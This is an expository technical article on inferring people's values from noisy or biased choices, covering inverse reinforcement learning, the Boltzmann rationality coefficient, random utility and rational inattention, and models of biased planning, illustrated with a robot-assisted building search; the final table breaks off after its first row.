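# Models of imperfect human choice as evidence about what people value

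## Why inferring values requires a model of how people choose

Inferring what people value from what they do means reasoning backwards from a choice to the concerns that would explain it. Economists do this when they estimate what commuters would pay for a shorter journey. Engineers do it when they want a machine to serve a goal that nobody has managed to write down exactly. The statistical methods vary, but they all include a rule that gives the probability of each possible choice, given a supposed set of values. Statisticians call this rule the likelihood, though "observation model" is more descriptive.

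In the simplest observation model, a person always picks the option that best serves their values. Real people slip, think only a step or two ahead, hold false beliefs, and stop relying on advisers they no longer trust. Models of imperfect choice include these failings in the likelihood so that an observer does not mistake them for values.

Suppose a person is about to search a building where a gunman may be hiding. They deploy an armoured robot, which can protect them but takes time to deploy. The natural conclusion is that they care more about staying unhurt than about finishing quickly. This assumes that people who care about their health usually deploy the robot in this situation, and that people in a hurry usually don't. Without some such assumption, the choice is not evidence of what the person values. Someone who tosses a coin at every door deploys the robot half the time, whatever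 they value. Someone who obeys an adviser reveals only what the adviser recommended. Someone who has misunderstood the controls may do the opposite of what they want. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) mentions a similar case, in which a person using an unfamiliar interface steers a robotic arm badly and the robot infers the wrong goal.

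### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule turns the premise into arithmetic. Before seeing the choice, an observer gives each hypothesis about the person a probability, the prior. The likelihood is the probability of the observed choice if that hypothesis is true. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the posterior, which is the probability of each hypothesis after the choice. With *w* for a hypothesis about the person's values and *a* for the action:

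$$P(w \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid w)\,P(w)}{\sum_{w'} P(a \mid w')\,P(w')}$$

When there are only two hypotheses it is easier to work with odds:

$$\frac{P(w_1 \mid a)}{P(w_2 \mid a)} = \frac{P(a \mid w_1)}{P(a \mid w_2)} \times \frac{P(w_1)}{P(w_2)}$$

The middle fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the choice is under one set of values than under the other. Suppose cautious people deploy the robot 90% of the time and hurried people 20% of the time. Seeing the robot deployed gives a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 in favour of caution. An observer who began at even odds moves to 4.5 to 1, or about an 82% probability that the person is cautious. For the coin-tosser the ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1, so the odds don't change.

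The choice affects this calculation only through the likelihood ratio, which depends entirely on the assumed percentages. If we swapped the 90% and the 20%, the same choice would favor the opposite conclusion by 4.5 to 1.

### Reward functions and inverse reinforcement learning

Words like "cautious" and "hurried" are too vague to yield percentages, so researchers usually use a reward function. It gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person likes better. When several goals compete, the reward function is often a weighted sum, and each reward weight expresses how much the person cares about one goal relative to the others.

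Inverse reinforcement learning takes its name from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and the program finds the behaviour, whereas inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward function. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) takes its definition from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who in 1998 posed the problem as finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given a model of its environment and records of its behaviour and what it senses. Describing the agent as "optimising" already assumes something about how it chooses.

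Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, treated the observed behaviour as optimal and worked out the set of all reward functions that would make it so. This set is large, a problem they call degeneracy. More data of the same kind does not solve it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, observe that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward function undetermined. To choose one reward function, Ng and Russell proposed heuristics that favour one under which the observed behaviour most clearly outperforms the alternatives.

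Ramachandran and Amir assign probabilities to the whole range of reward functions that could explain an agent's behavior. In their example, an agent keeps returning to one state, where chance determines whether it stays or moves to one of two others. The agent may value the state it returns to, or it may go there for the chance of reaching one of the other two. A posterior over reward functions preserves this uncertainty, which a single best answer would hide. Their likelihood also makes good actions more probable than bad ones but still allows for bad ones, so the method does not need an infallible demonstrator.

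To test it, they simulated random worlds of 10 to 1,000 states with two kinds of flawed agent. They cut one agent's learning short before it found the best behaviour, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Their estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's method. The researchers could measure this because they had written the rewards themselves, but studies of human subjects have no comparable known rewards to check estimates against.

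Researchers have since applied the approach to problems much larger than toy worlds. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a study that used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer travellers' route preferences and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

### A door, a threat and two hypotheses

The search for the gunman comes from a simulation by Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, and their numbers make a convenient worked example. A threat is present at a site with probability *d* = 0.7, the setting for their high-risk missions. Going in unprotected costs 10 units of health if there is a threat and nothing if there isn't. Protection prevents any injury but always costs 10 units of time. (In the simulation a drone also scans each site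 to refine the estimate of the threat, and a second robot recommends what to do. Both complications can wait.) The person's reward is

$$R = -w \times (\text{health lost}) - (1-w) \times (\text{time lost})$$

where *w*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on health and 1 − *w* the weight on time. The person has to decide before finding out whether anyone is inside, so what matters is the expected reward, the average over the two possibilities:

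$$E[R \mid \text{protection}] = -10(1-w)$$

$$E[R \mid \text{no protection}] = -(0.7 \times 10)\,w = -7w$$

In the simulation, the recommending robot distributes probability over every possible value of *w*. Two values are enough to follow the reasoning: *w* = 0.3 for a hurried person and *w* = 0.8 for a cautious one.

| Hypothesis | Expected reward, protection | Expected reward, no protection | Better option |
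|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0.3 | −7 | −2.1 | no protection |
| *w* = 0.8 | −2 | −5.6 | protection |

The two options tie when 10(1 − *w*) = 7*w*, which gives *w* = 10/17, or about 0.59. Protection is better than walking straight in when *w* is above that value and worse when it is below.

*w* is an exchange rate between one unit of health and one unit of time, so its meaning changes with the units, and it isn't a general measure of caution. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Shi, Lyons and Yang, 2023) describes experiments with human participants in which an unprotected encounter reduced health by 5 points and deploying the armoured robot took about 15 seconds. Replacing the two tens in the formulas with 5 and 15, and keeping *d* at 0.7, raises the value of *w* at which the two choices tie to about 0.81. A person with *w* = 0.8 would then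 go in unprotected.

Estimating *w* lets an observer predict what the person will do when circumstances change. If the chance of a threat falls to 0.2, going in unprotected has an expected reward of −1.6 for the person with *w* = 0.8, against −2 for protection, so the cautious person no longer deploys the robot. An observer who had only recorded the habit of deploying it would predict the wrong action. Rawat and Rust give an economic case with the same structure. Denmark has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world and has varied it little, so past behaviour gives almost no direct evidence of what a lower tax would do. Economists estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then calculated how the same owners would respond to rates the country had never tried.

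### What happens if the person never errs

If the observer assumes that the person always takes the option with the higher expected reward, the likelihood becomes 1 for that option and 0 for the other. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) represents this likelihood as an indicator function, which takes only the values 0 and 1.

Start from even odds, and let the person choose protection. That choice has probability 1 under *w* = 0.8 and probability 0 under *w* = 0.3, so the posterior for *w* = 0.8 is

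$$\frac{1 \times 0.5}{1 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0.5} = 1$$

One choice has made the observer permanently certain. Even an observer who had been 99% sure that the person was hurried would end up certain of the opposite. This should look suspicious, because people sometimes press the wrong button, and here a single press outweighs any amount of earlier evidence short of certainty.

At the next site the threat is again 0.7 and the costs are the same, but the person goes in without protection. The two choices together have probability 1 × 0 = 0 under *w* = 0.8 and 0 × 1 = 0 under *w* = 0.3. Because they are impossible under both hypotheses, every term in the denominator of Bayes' rule is zero, and the posterior is 0/0, which is undefined.

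Allowing *w* to take any value from 0 to 1 does not fix the calculation. The choice of protection eliminates every weight below 10/17, and the choice to go without eliminates every weight above it. Only 10/17 remains, where the two options tie exactly, and a prior that spreads smoothly over the range gives that single value a probability of zero. The person's values may have changed between the two choices, but an observer who lets *w* vary freely from site to site can explain any sequence of choices and therefore cannot predict them.

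Rawat and Rust call this failure statistical degeneracy. No hypothesis fits the behaviour, which is nearly the reverse of the problem that troubled Ng and Russell, where too many reward functions fitted it. Economists run into statistical degeneracy whenever people in the same recorded circumstances choose differently, as happens in practically every data set. They usually keep the assumption that people choose perfectly, but suppose that each person also responds to something the analyst cannot see, such as a sore knee or an urgent call on the radio. They treat this unseen part as a random addition to the reward. Rawat and Rust interpret Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood as treating the same variation as error in optimising. For a one-off choice like the one at the door, both readings can produce the same formula. They still differ on whether the person who went in unprotected made a mistake,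 and the choices alone are not enough to determine which is right.

On either reading the zeros disappear, so inference can resume. In the invented example, the cautious person (*w* = 0.8) chooses protection 90% of the time and the hurried person (*w* = 0.3) 20% of the time, so choosing protection favours *w* = 0.8 by 4.5 to 1. Going without has a probability of 10% under *w* = 0.8 and 80% under *w* = 0.3, which favours *w* = 0.3 by 8 to 1. Together, the two choices put the odds on *w* = 0.8 at 4.5 to 8, a probability of 36%. The observer leans slightly towards *w* = 0.3 but remains unsure, which is sensible after one choice in each direction.

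### Noise, limits and distrust

The invented percentages have to come from somewhere, and researchers have looked in three places.

Noise is the most common source of mistakes. Under the noisy choice rule, a person is more likely to choose options with higher expected reward, but could choose any option. The person at the door has the right beliefs and goal but occasionally does the worse thing, more often when the options have similar expected rewards. These slips have no consistent direction, so an observer who knows how noisy the person is can average them out over many choices.

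Errors caused by limits on thought and knowledge are harder to average out. Suppose the person with *w* = 0.8 believes the chance of a threat is 0.2 when it is really 0.7. This person goes in unprotected at every site. An observer who assumes the person knows the true figure will conclude that *w* is probably below 0.59, and will grow more confident in this wrong conclusion with each site. Hong and colleagues point to decades of work in behavioural economics on such systematic biases, including short-sightedness and optimism. An observer can make the same mistake about a language model. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) warn that a model may appear selfish in a cooperation game because its planning is limited. They therefore estimate the model's preferences jointly with separate parameters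 for how far ahead it plans, how heavily it discounts the future and how often it lapses.

A person's choice can depend on how much they trust an adviser. In the missions that Bhat and colleagues simulated, the person chooses after hearing a robot's recommendation. They may simply adopt it or, if they have lost trust in the robot, rely on their own judgement instead, which researchers call disuse. So a person who takes protection because the robot recommended it may well have *w* = 0.3.

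## The noisy choice rule and its rationality coefficient

The figures of 90% for the cautious person and 20% for the hurried one were guesses. The noisy choice rule replaces them with a formula that needs only the expected rewards and one further number, κ:

$$P(a \mid w) = \frac{\exp(\kappa\,E[R \mid a, w])}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\kappa\,E[R \mid a', w])}$$

Each option has a weight, exp(κ × expected reward), and the person picks it with probability equal to its share of the total weight. Economists call this the logit model, and computer scientists call it softmax or Boltzmann rationality. Many papers write β for κ.

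κ is the rationality coefficient. When it is 0, all the weights equal 1 and the person chooses at random. As it grows, the best option's share approaches 1, and the rule turns into the perfect chooser whose one slip wrecked the inference in the previous section.

With two options, only the difference in expected reward matters. In the running example that difference is

$$\Delta = -10(1-w) + 10dw = 10w(1+d) - 10$$

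and the rule becomes

$$P(\text{protection} \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\kappa\Delta)}$$

The product κΔ is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the person chooses protection. At *d* = 0.7, Δ is −4.9 for the hurried person (*w* = 0.3) and 3.6 for the cautious one (*w* = 0.8).

| κ | Protection, *w* = 0.3 | Protection, *w* = 0.8 | Choosing protection favours *w* = 0.8 by | Going without favours *w* = 0.3 by |
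|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.380 | 0.589 | 1.55 | 1.51 |
| 1 | 0.0074 | 0.973 | 132 | 37 |

An observer who starts at even odds and sees the person choose protection ends up 99.2% sure that *w* = 0.8 if κ = 1, but the same choice leaves the observer only 61% sure if κ = 0.1.

The rule also handles one choice in each direction. At κ = 1, the pair favours *w* = 0.8 by about 3.5 to 1. One of the two choices must have been a slip, and a slip that leaves the cautious person 3.6 worse off is more likely than one that leaves the hurried person 4.9 worse off. The guessed percentages favoured the hurried person instead.

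### Random utility

Why exponentials? One answer is that the person responds to things the observer can't see. Suppose each option has a true value to the person of

$$U_a = E[R \mid a] + \varepsilon_a$$

where ε is the unseen part, and the person always takes the option with the highest *U*. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927, with a normal (bell-curve) distribution for ε. The noisy choice rule needs a Gumbel distribution instead, a lopsided bell with a longer tail on the high side:

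$$P(\varepsilon < x) = \exp(-e^{-\kappa x})$$

The person takes protection when the unseen part for going without falls below ε + Δ, where ε is now the unseen part for protection. Averaging over ε, and substituting *z* = exp(−κε), gives

$$P(\text{protection}) = \int_0^\infty e^{-z}\, e^{-z\exp(-\kappa\Delta)}\,dz = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\kappa\Delta)}$$

which is the rule. The standard deviation of ε is about 1.28/κ, so κ = 1 means unseen influences worth a unit or so of reward. κ = 0.1 means influences worth about 13 units, more than the whole cost of protection.

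McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, reports that if the errors are independent and share one distribution, only the Gumbel distribution yields the rule for choices among any number of options. It is hard to say why unseen influences should follow that distribution, and Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, say that there is no clear economic or psychological justification for assuming it.

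R. Duncan Luce had derived the same family of formulas differently in 1959. He assumed that the relative odds of choosing between two options stay the same when other options become available, an axiom economists call independence from irrelevant alternatives. It follows that each option has a positive score and that the probability of choosing it is proportional to that score. If the score is exponential in reward, this is the noisy choice rule.

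On this reading, nobody has to err, and the noise can come from differences between people. McFadden points out that a person whose tastes vary from one choice to the next, as in Thurstone's model, is formally equivalent to a group of people with fixed but differing tastes who each choose once. An observer who pools choices from many people may therefore fit a low κ even if each person is perfectly consistent.

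### Paying for information

The other derivation treats noise as a saving. Working out which option is best takes effort, and a person who counts that effort as a cost will stop short of certainty. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start from a person with some initial tendency *p*₀(*a*) to take each option before evaluating it. Shifting that tendency costs something. They assume that the cost of making an event certain depends only on its probability, that the costs of successive steps add up, and that rarer events cost more. Only a logarithm satisfies all of this. The person then picks the probabilities *p* that maximise

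$$\sum_a p(a)\,E[R \mid a] \;-\; \frac{1}{\kappa}\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}$$

The second sum measures how far the final behaviour has moved from the initial tendency, and 1/κ is the price per unit of movement. Setting the derivative with respect to each *p*(*a*) to zero, while keeping the total probability at one, makes log(*p*/*p*₀) equal to κ*E*[*R* | *a*] plus a constant. Hence

$$p(a) \propto p_0(a)\exp(\kappa\,E[R \mid a])$$

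If the cautious person has κ = 1 and starts from a fifty-fifty tendency, choosing protection with certainty brings an expected reward of −2 and takes log 2, or 0.69, in effort, for a net total of −2.69. Following the rule brings an expected reward of −2.10 and takes 0.57 in effort, for a net total of −2.67. The rule's total is very slightly higher, even with its 2.7% chance of the wrong choice.

The initial tendency, *p*₀, affects what an observer can infer from a choice. A person with κ = 0 acts on habit, which may favour one option. Suppose training has left everyone with an initial tendency of 90% towards protection, and κ = 0.1. Then the hurried person takes protection 85% of the time and the cautious one 93%, so seeing someone take protection favours the hypothesis that they are cautious by only 1.10 to 1. An observer who ignored the habit would calculate 1.55 to 1.

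Matějka and McKay give a more psychological version. Their decision maker doesn't know the payoffs but can ask any questions before choosing, and each unit of uncertainty removed subtracts λ from the final payoff. The person then takes whichever option looks best given the answers. The resulting choice probabilities have the same form as Ortega and Braun's, with κ = 1/λ. If the options look alike beforehand, the initial tendencies are equal and the formula reduces to the plain noisy choice rule. All the mistakes come from uncertainty that wasn't worth removing. Multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect on choices as dividing λ by ten, so people choose better when more is at stake.

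Choices can sometimes be used to distinguish the two derivations. In a random utility model, adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. Matějka and McKay construct a case where it does. A person with a safe option and an unpromising risky one takes the safe one without investigating. Adding a third option that could bring a large gain or a large loss makes investigation worthwhile, and what the person learns sometimes favours the first risky option. But this test needs choices from more than one situation. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for any single set of prior beliefs, a model of costly information can reproduce any additive random utility model, given a suitable measure of information cost.

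A good fit is therefore weak evidence about the source of the noise, and the source affects how others should respond. If the noise comes from ignorance, better information would change the person's choices but not their values. If it comes from a concern missing from the model, a machine that corrects the apparent mistake is overriding something the person wanted.

### Sequences, comparisons and other feedback

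At the door the person chooses once. In most inverse reinforcement learning problems an action also changes what the person can do next, and the exponent has to include the future. Write *s* for the person's present situation, *s′* for the next one, *r* for the immediate reward and γ for a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Then

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,E[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \frac{1}{\kappa}\log\sum_a \exp(\kappa\,Q(s,a))$$

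and the person picks *a* with probability proportional to exp(κ*Q*(*s*,*a*)). The calculation starts at the final step and works backwards. This is the model behind maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. The name refers to a demonstrator who collects reward while otherwise randomising as much as possible, and Hong and colleagues note that this is equivalent to the noisy choice rule. Researchers tend to prefer it to Ramachandran and Amir's method on large problems, because it searches for one best reward function and does not have to maintain a probability for every candidate.

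When people plan ahead, the same action can be different evidence about their values. Suppose there are two sites with *d* = 0.7, the armoured robot's battery lasts for one deployment, κ = 1 and γ = 1. The cautious person can deploy the robot now (−2) and face the second site unprotected (−5.6), for a total of −7.60. Or they can go in unprotected now (−5.6) and keep the robot, which makes the second site worth log(exp(−2) + exp(−5.6)) = −1.97, for a total of −7.57. The cautious person therefore deploys the robot at the first site only 49% of the time, while the hurried person still almost never deploys it there. Going in unprotected at the first site now favours *w* = 0.3 by about 2 to 1, compared with 37 to 1 when there was a fresh robot at each site, because a cautious person might be saving the battery.

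The second site came out slightly better than −2, the best the person could do there, because this version of the rule adds a small bonus for having a choice. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) instead sets *V* to the average reward that the person's own noisy choices will bring, which is −2.10 here. This counts future slips as a loss and raises the chance of deploying at once to 52%. The difference is small here, but "Boltzmann-rational" doesn't always refer to the same likelihood in different papers.

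Comparisons need no look-ahead. A person sees two complete courses of behaviour, A and B, and says which is better:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{\exp(\kappa\,r(A))}{\exp(\kappa\,r(A)) + \exp(\kappa\,r(B))}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Developers of language models use it to learn from human ratings. Raters mark the better of two answers, and the developers fit a reward function that makes those choices probable. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time, the rationality coefficient κ times the reward gap is about 1. The same percentage could come from careless raters and a large gap or from careful raters and a small one.

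The rule also covers stopping a robot partway. The person chooses among the possible stopping times, and the reward of each is the reward of the robot's behaviour up to that point. In 2020 Jeon, Milli and Dragan showed how to treat many sorts of feedback this way, by listing what the person could have said or done and matching each possibility to the behaviour the person would be endorsing. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies their scheme to six types of feedback, including ratings, corrections and demonstrations.

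### When κ can be folded into the reward

Suppose the observer gives health and time separate weights, θ₁ and θ₂, that need not add up to one. Doubling κ and halving both weights leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the observer cannot tell the two descriptions apart, however much data they have. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* explains that the data identify only the products of κ and the weights, and that analysts commonly set κ to 1 and estimate the weights. Bierlaire adds that κ still exists, which is important to remember when applying the model in a specific context.

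The running example is different because its weights are *w* and 1 − *w*. Fixing their sum at one fixes the scale of reward, so κ becomes a separate quantity. The log-odds of protection are

$$10\kappa w(1+d) - 10\kappa$$

Unlimited observations at one threat level reveal this number exactly, but it is one number and there are two unknowns. All three people in this table take protection 97.3% of the time when *d* = 0.7:

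| κ | *w* | Protection at *d* = 0.7 | Protection at *d* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.94 | 97.3% | 68% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 97.3% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 97.3% | 3% |

A second threat level separates them. For the person with *w* = 0.80, the log-odds are 3.6 at *d* = 0.7 and −0.4 at *d* = 0.2. The difference of 4 equals 10κ*w* × 0.5, so κ*w* = 0.8. Substituting this into the formula at *d* = 0.7 gives 13.6 − 10κ = 3.6, so κ = 1 and *w* = 0.8.

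Some noise helps the observer here. Perfect choosers with *w* = 0.65 and *w* = 0.8 both always take protection at *d* = 0.7, so an observer learns only that each *w* is above 0.59. Noisy choosers with the same values of *w* and κ = 1 take it 74% and 97% of the time, so an observer who knows κ can tell them apart. Chan and colleagues, whose observer also knew the correct κ, found the same effect with simulated people in 20 small random worlds. Given enough data, they inferred rewards more accurately from noisy choosers with κ = 10 than from perfect ones. They also proved that noisy choices can be arbitrarily more informative than perfect ones.

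Since κ multiplies reward, its meaning depends on the units of reward. If we recorded health and time in tenths of a unit, every 10 in the formulas would become 100, and κ = 1 would describe a far steadier person. Yet Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) report in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier work often left κ out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one fixed value for every type of feedback. Using a single value is hard to defend even when the scale of reward can be chosen freely. If a person expresses the same values through comparisons and demonstrations, an analyst may set κ to 1 for one of them by convention, but then has to estimate κ for the other, because it depends on how much harder the person finds that kind of feedback.

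### Setting κ too high or too low

Suppose the hurried person's choices are very noisy, with κ = 0.1, and they take protection 38% of the time. An observer who assumes κ = 1 watches five visits. In about 28% of such runs, the person takes protection at least three times. If they take it exactly three times, the observer puts the odds at about 1,640 to 1 in favor of *w* = 0.8, which is the wrong value. With the correct κ, the odds would still favor that value, but only by 1.6 to 1, so later visits could easily correct the error.

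In the reverse case, the person is cautious and steady (κ = 1), but the observer assumes κ = 0.1. The observer still leans the right way, but learns more slowly. Ten choices of protection in a row bring the odds to about 80 to 1, whereas a single choice would have been enough with the correct κ.

Ghosal and colleagues found this asymmetry in simulations. A simulated person gave feedback about routes across a grid of coloured squares, and an observer inferred how much the person valued each colour. The researchers compared the inferences made with a default κ of 1, the true κ, and an estimate fitted beforehand. To get the estimate, they gave the person known reward functions to act on, collected 20 pieces of feedback, and found the κ that made the feedback most probable. When the person was very noisy, the fitted value did much better than the default and about as well as the true one. Overestimating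 κ did much more damage than underestimating it. Fitting κ also helped with some simulated people who made systematic errors, such as short-sighted ones, but not with optimistic ones.

They advise assuming a lower κ when in doubt. One reason is that if the person makes a mistake, the probability of that mistake under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed κ rises. In the running example, the chance that the cautious person goes in unprotected is 2.7% at κ = 1 and 0.07% at κ = 2.

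They also offer a proof that a low κ does no harm when the person never errs, because the true reward function remains among the best-fitting ones. The proof has a gap because it compares only the numerators of the noisy choice rule, and the denominator also depends on the reward function. For example, if someone with *w* = 0.8 always takes protection at *d* = 0.7, the best-fitting value is *w* = 1 at any positive κ, because the rule makes protection more probable as *w* increases.

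Guessing a low κ can also mislead the observer when the person does make mistakes. Suppose the observer has watched the person with κ = 1 and *w* = 0.8 thousands of times, always at *d* = 0.7, and assumes κ = 0.5. The best-fitting weight is again *w* = 1. At *d* = 0.2, this observer expects the person to take protection 73% of the time, but the person takes it 40% of the time. Guessing low is therefore sound advice for an observer who has seen only a handful of choices, because the main risk then is overconfidence. When the observer has a lot of data from one kind of situation, guessing κ too high or too low leads to an error in *w*.

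Underestimating κ also causes problems when the observer decides what to ask. Ghosal and colleagues found that even when κ is the same for demonstrations and comparisons, demonstrations give the most information if people are highly rational, and comparisons give the most if people are noisy. A noisy demonstrator can produce any of a huge number of behaviours, most of which reveal little. A comparison limits the person to two options, which the observer selects to be informative. In one simulation, κ was 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons. An observer that assumed 1 for both chose its questions badly, partly because it underrated the comparisons.

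Their test with real people had only seven volunteers, who gave comparisons and demonstrations for five reward functions on the same kind of grid. The researchers made the demonstrations hard by making the controls slippery. Fitting κ improved inference from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people got nearly right anyway. It helped most when the observer could choose between the two kinds of feedback.

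The researchers could fit κ only because they had assigned the volunteers' goals. They concede that getting people to adopt a known reward function may be difficult in other settings. People also may not be as careful with an assigned goal as with one of their own. The alternative is to estimate κ and people's values together from ordinary choices, which again requires varied situations.

### Duplicate options

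Suppose the search team buys a second armoured robot, identical to the first but painted blue. The person at the door can now send the red robot, send the blue one, or go in unprotected. The colour doesn't matter to anyone, but each robot adds its own weight to the sum in the noisy choice rule. At κ = 0.1, the hurried person's probability of taking protection rises from 38% to 55%, and the cautious person's from 59% to 74%. This changes the evidence that each choice gives about *w*. Taking protection now favours *w* = 0.8 by 1.35 to 1, down from 1.55 to 1, and going without favours *w* = 0.3 by 1.74 to 1, up from 1.51 to 1.

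The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's axiom in 1960, and economists usually illustrate it with a red bus and a blue bus. In random utility terms, the problem is the assumption that the unseen parts of utility are independent. Any unseen reason that draws someone to the red robot should also draw them to the blue one. McFadden's *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* later relaxed the independence assumption by applying the logit formula to groups of similar alternatives. Matějka and McKay's model avoids the problem without modification, because a decision maker who knows in advance that two options have the same payoff has no reason to investigate both and treats them as one.

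With two robots, an analyst can merge the duplicates by hand. With a robot arm carrying a mug across a kitchen, there is a continuum of paths, each nearly a duplicate of its neighbours, and no obvious place to draw the boundaries. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose dividing each path's weight by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

$$P(\xi) \propto \frac{\exp(\kappa R(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi'} s(\xi, \xi')}$$

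Here ξ is a path and *s* is a similarity score, which is highest for paths with identical features (such as distance from a laptop) and falls towards zero as the features diverge. With the red and blue robots, the denominator is twice as large for each robot as for going without a robot, so the probabilities return to 38% and 59%.

To see whether people behave this way, they showed online participants a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group had an equally short route on each side, and 47.5% went left. A second group, of 37 people, had the same left route and three similar ones on the right. The noisy choice rule predicts that 23% of this group will go left, and the new model predicts 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%. The noisy choice rule's prediction was clearly too low, while the new model's error is small enough to be chance in a group of this size. People also favoured one of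 the three right-hand routes over the others, which neither model predicted.

In simulations, Bobu and colleagues found that the noisy choice rule learns too little about preferences from a demonstration in a crowded region and too much from one in a sparse region, as it did with protection and going without. They then asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm and inferred each person's preferences from one demonstration at a time. Because nobody can list every path, they compared each demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. When the task was to keep a mug of coffee away from a laptop, the new model gave more consistent answers from sample to sample than the noisy choice rule if the samples had 100 paths or fewer, but had no advantage with larger samples. When they pooled all 12 demonstrations, the noisy choice rule was more consistent. They suspect that the few demonstrations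 in sparse regions dominated its answer every time, in which case its consistency is little evidence that the answer was right.

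## Models of limited foresight, memory and belief

Under the noisy choice rule a person makes mistakes, but still chooses the option with the higher expected reward at least half the time, whatever κ is. At κ = 1, the cautious person (*w* = 0.8) who believes the chance of a threat is 0.2 when it is really 0.7 takes protection 40% of the time. An observer who calculates with 0.7 cannot explain this rate with *w* = 0.8 at any κ, because protection is then the better option for a cautious person. The observer therefore has to lower *w*, and at κ = 1 the best fit is 0.56.

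The likelihood therefore has to model systematic errors explicitly. There are many kinds, so it helps to start from a formula for perfect choice and see what happens when one part of it is wrong.

### The Bellman update

Someone who makes a series of choices has to weigh what each one brings now against what it leaves for later. Let *V*(*s*) be the value of a situation *s*, meaning the total reward the person can expect from there on if they choose as well as possible. It satisfies an equation that bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

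$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

The expression in brackets is the immediate reward plus the discount factor γ times the value of the next situation. The sum averages this over the situations the action might lead to, and the maximum picks the best action. Since *V* appears on both sides, a program starts with *V* = 0 everywhere and repeatedly applies the right-hand side until the values settle. Each pass is called a Bellman update. The first pass counts only the immediate reward, the second adds the reward one step later, and so on.

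If the threat probability at the second site rises from 0.7 to 0.9 in the earlier search of two sites on a single battery charge, with γ = 1, the second site is worth −2 to the cautious person with the robot and −7.2 without it. Deploying at the first site then gives a total of −2 − 7.2 = −9.2, while keeping the robot gives −5.6 − 2 = −7.6, so the cautious person keeps it. Nobody who plans perfectly deploys at the first site, whatever their *w*, because anyone who wants the robot at all does better to save it for the more dangerous site. A cautious person who stops after one update compares −2 with −5.6 and deploys at the first site.

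### Breaking one part at a time

Chan and colleagues built models of biased people by changing one part of the Bellman update at a time. A parameter in each model sets the strength of the bias. Changing the maximum over actions gives the familiar model of a person who chooses noisily.

Altering the transition probabilities *P* gives a person who chooses well but has the wrong idea of what will happen. For the illusion of control, a tendency to overestimate one's power over chance events, the formula is

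$$P_n(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{P(s' \mid s,a)^n}{\sum_{s''} P(s'' \mid s,a)^n}$$

When *n* is above 1, the more likely outcome seems more certain than it is, and a person with a very large *n* acts as if it were sure to happen. When *n* is below 1, the outcomes seem closer to equally likely than they are. In the door example, a true threat probability of 0.7 becomes 0.84 for someone with *n* = 2 and 0.52 for someone with *n* = 0.1.

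Optimism depends on how good each outcome is:

$$P_\omega(s' \mid s,a) \propto P(s' \mid s,a)\,\exp\big(\omega\,[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')]\big)$$

A positive ω describes an optimist, who overestimates the probability of good outcomes, and a negative ω describes a pessimist. With ω = 0.3 and a true threat probability of 0.7, the cautious person thinks the probability of a threat is 0.17 and the hurried person (*w* = 0.3) thinks it is 0.49. They have seen the same evidence, but an encounter would lower the cautious person's utility by 8 and the hurried person's by 3. An optimist underestimates the probability of a bad outcome more the worse it would be for them, so their beliefs are evidence about what they value.

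To represent loss aversion, Chan and colleagues pass each reward through a function taken loosely from Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory:

$$f_c(\text{gain of } x) = \log(1+x), \qquad f_c(\text{loss of } x) = -c\,\log(1+x)$$

A large *c* gives losses more weight than gains. At the door every outcome is a loss or zero, so *c* multiplies both options equally and cannot change which is better. The logarithm can change the choice because it compresses big losses more than small ones. This makes risking a loss of 8 look less bad compared with a certain loss of 2, which pushes people towards going in unprotected.

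All of these biases move the point at which a person who never slips starts to take protection:

| Person at a single door, *d* = 0.7 | Takes protection if *w* is above |
|---|---|
| No bias | 0.59 |
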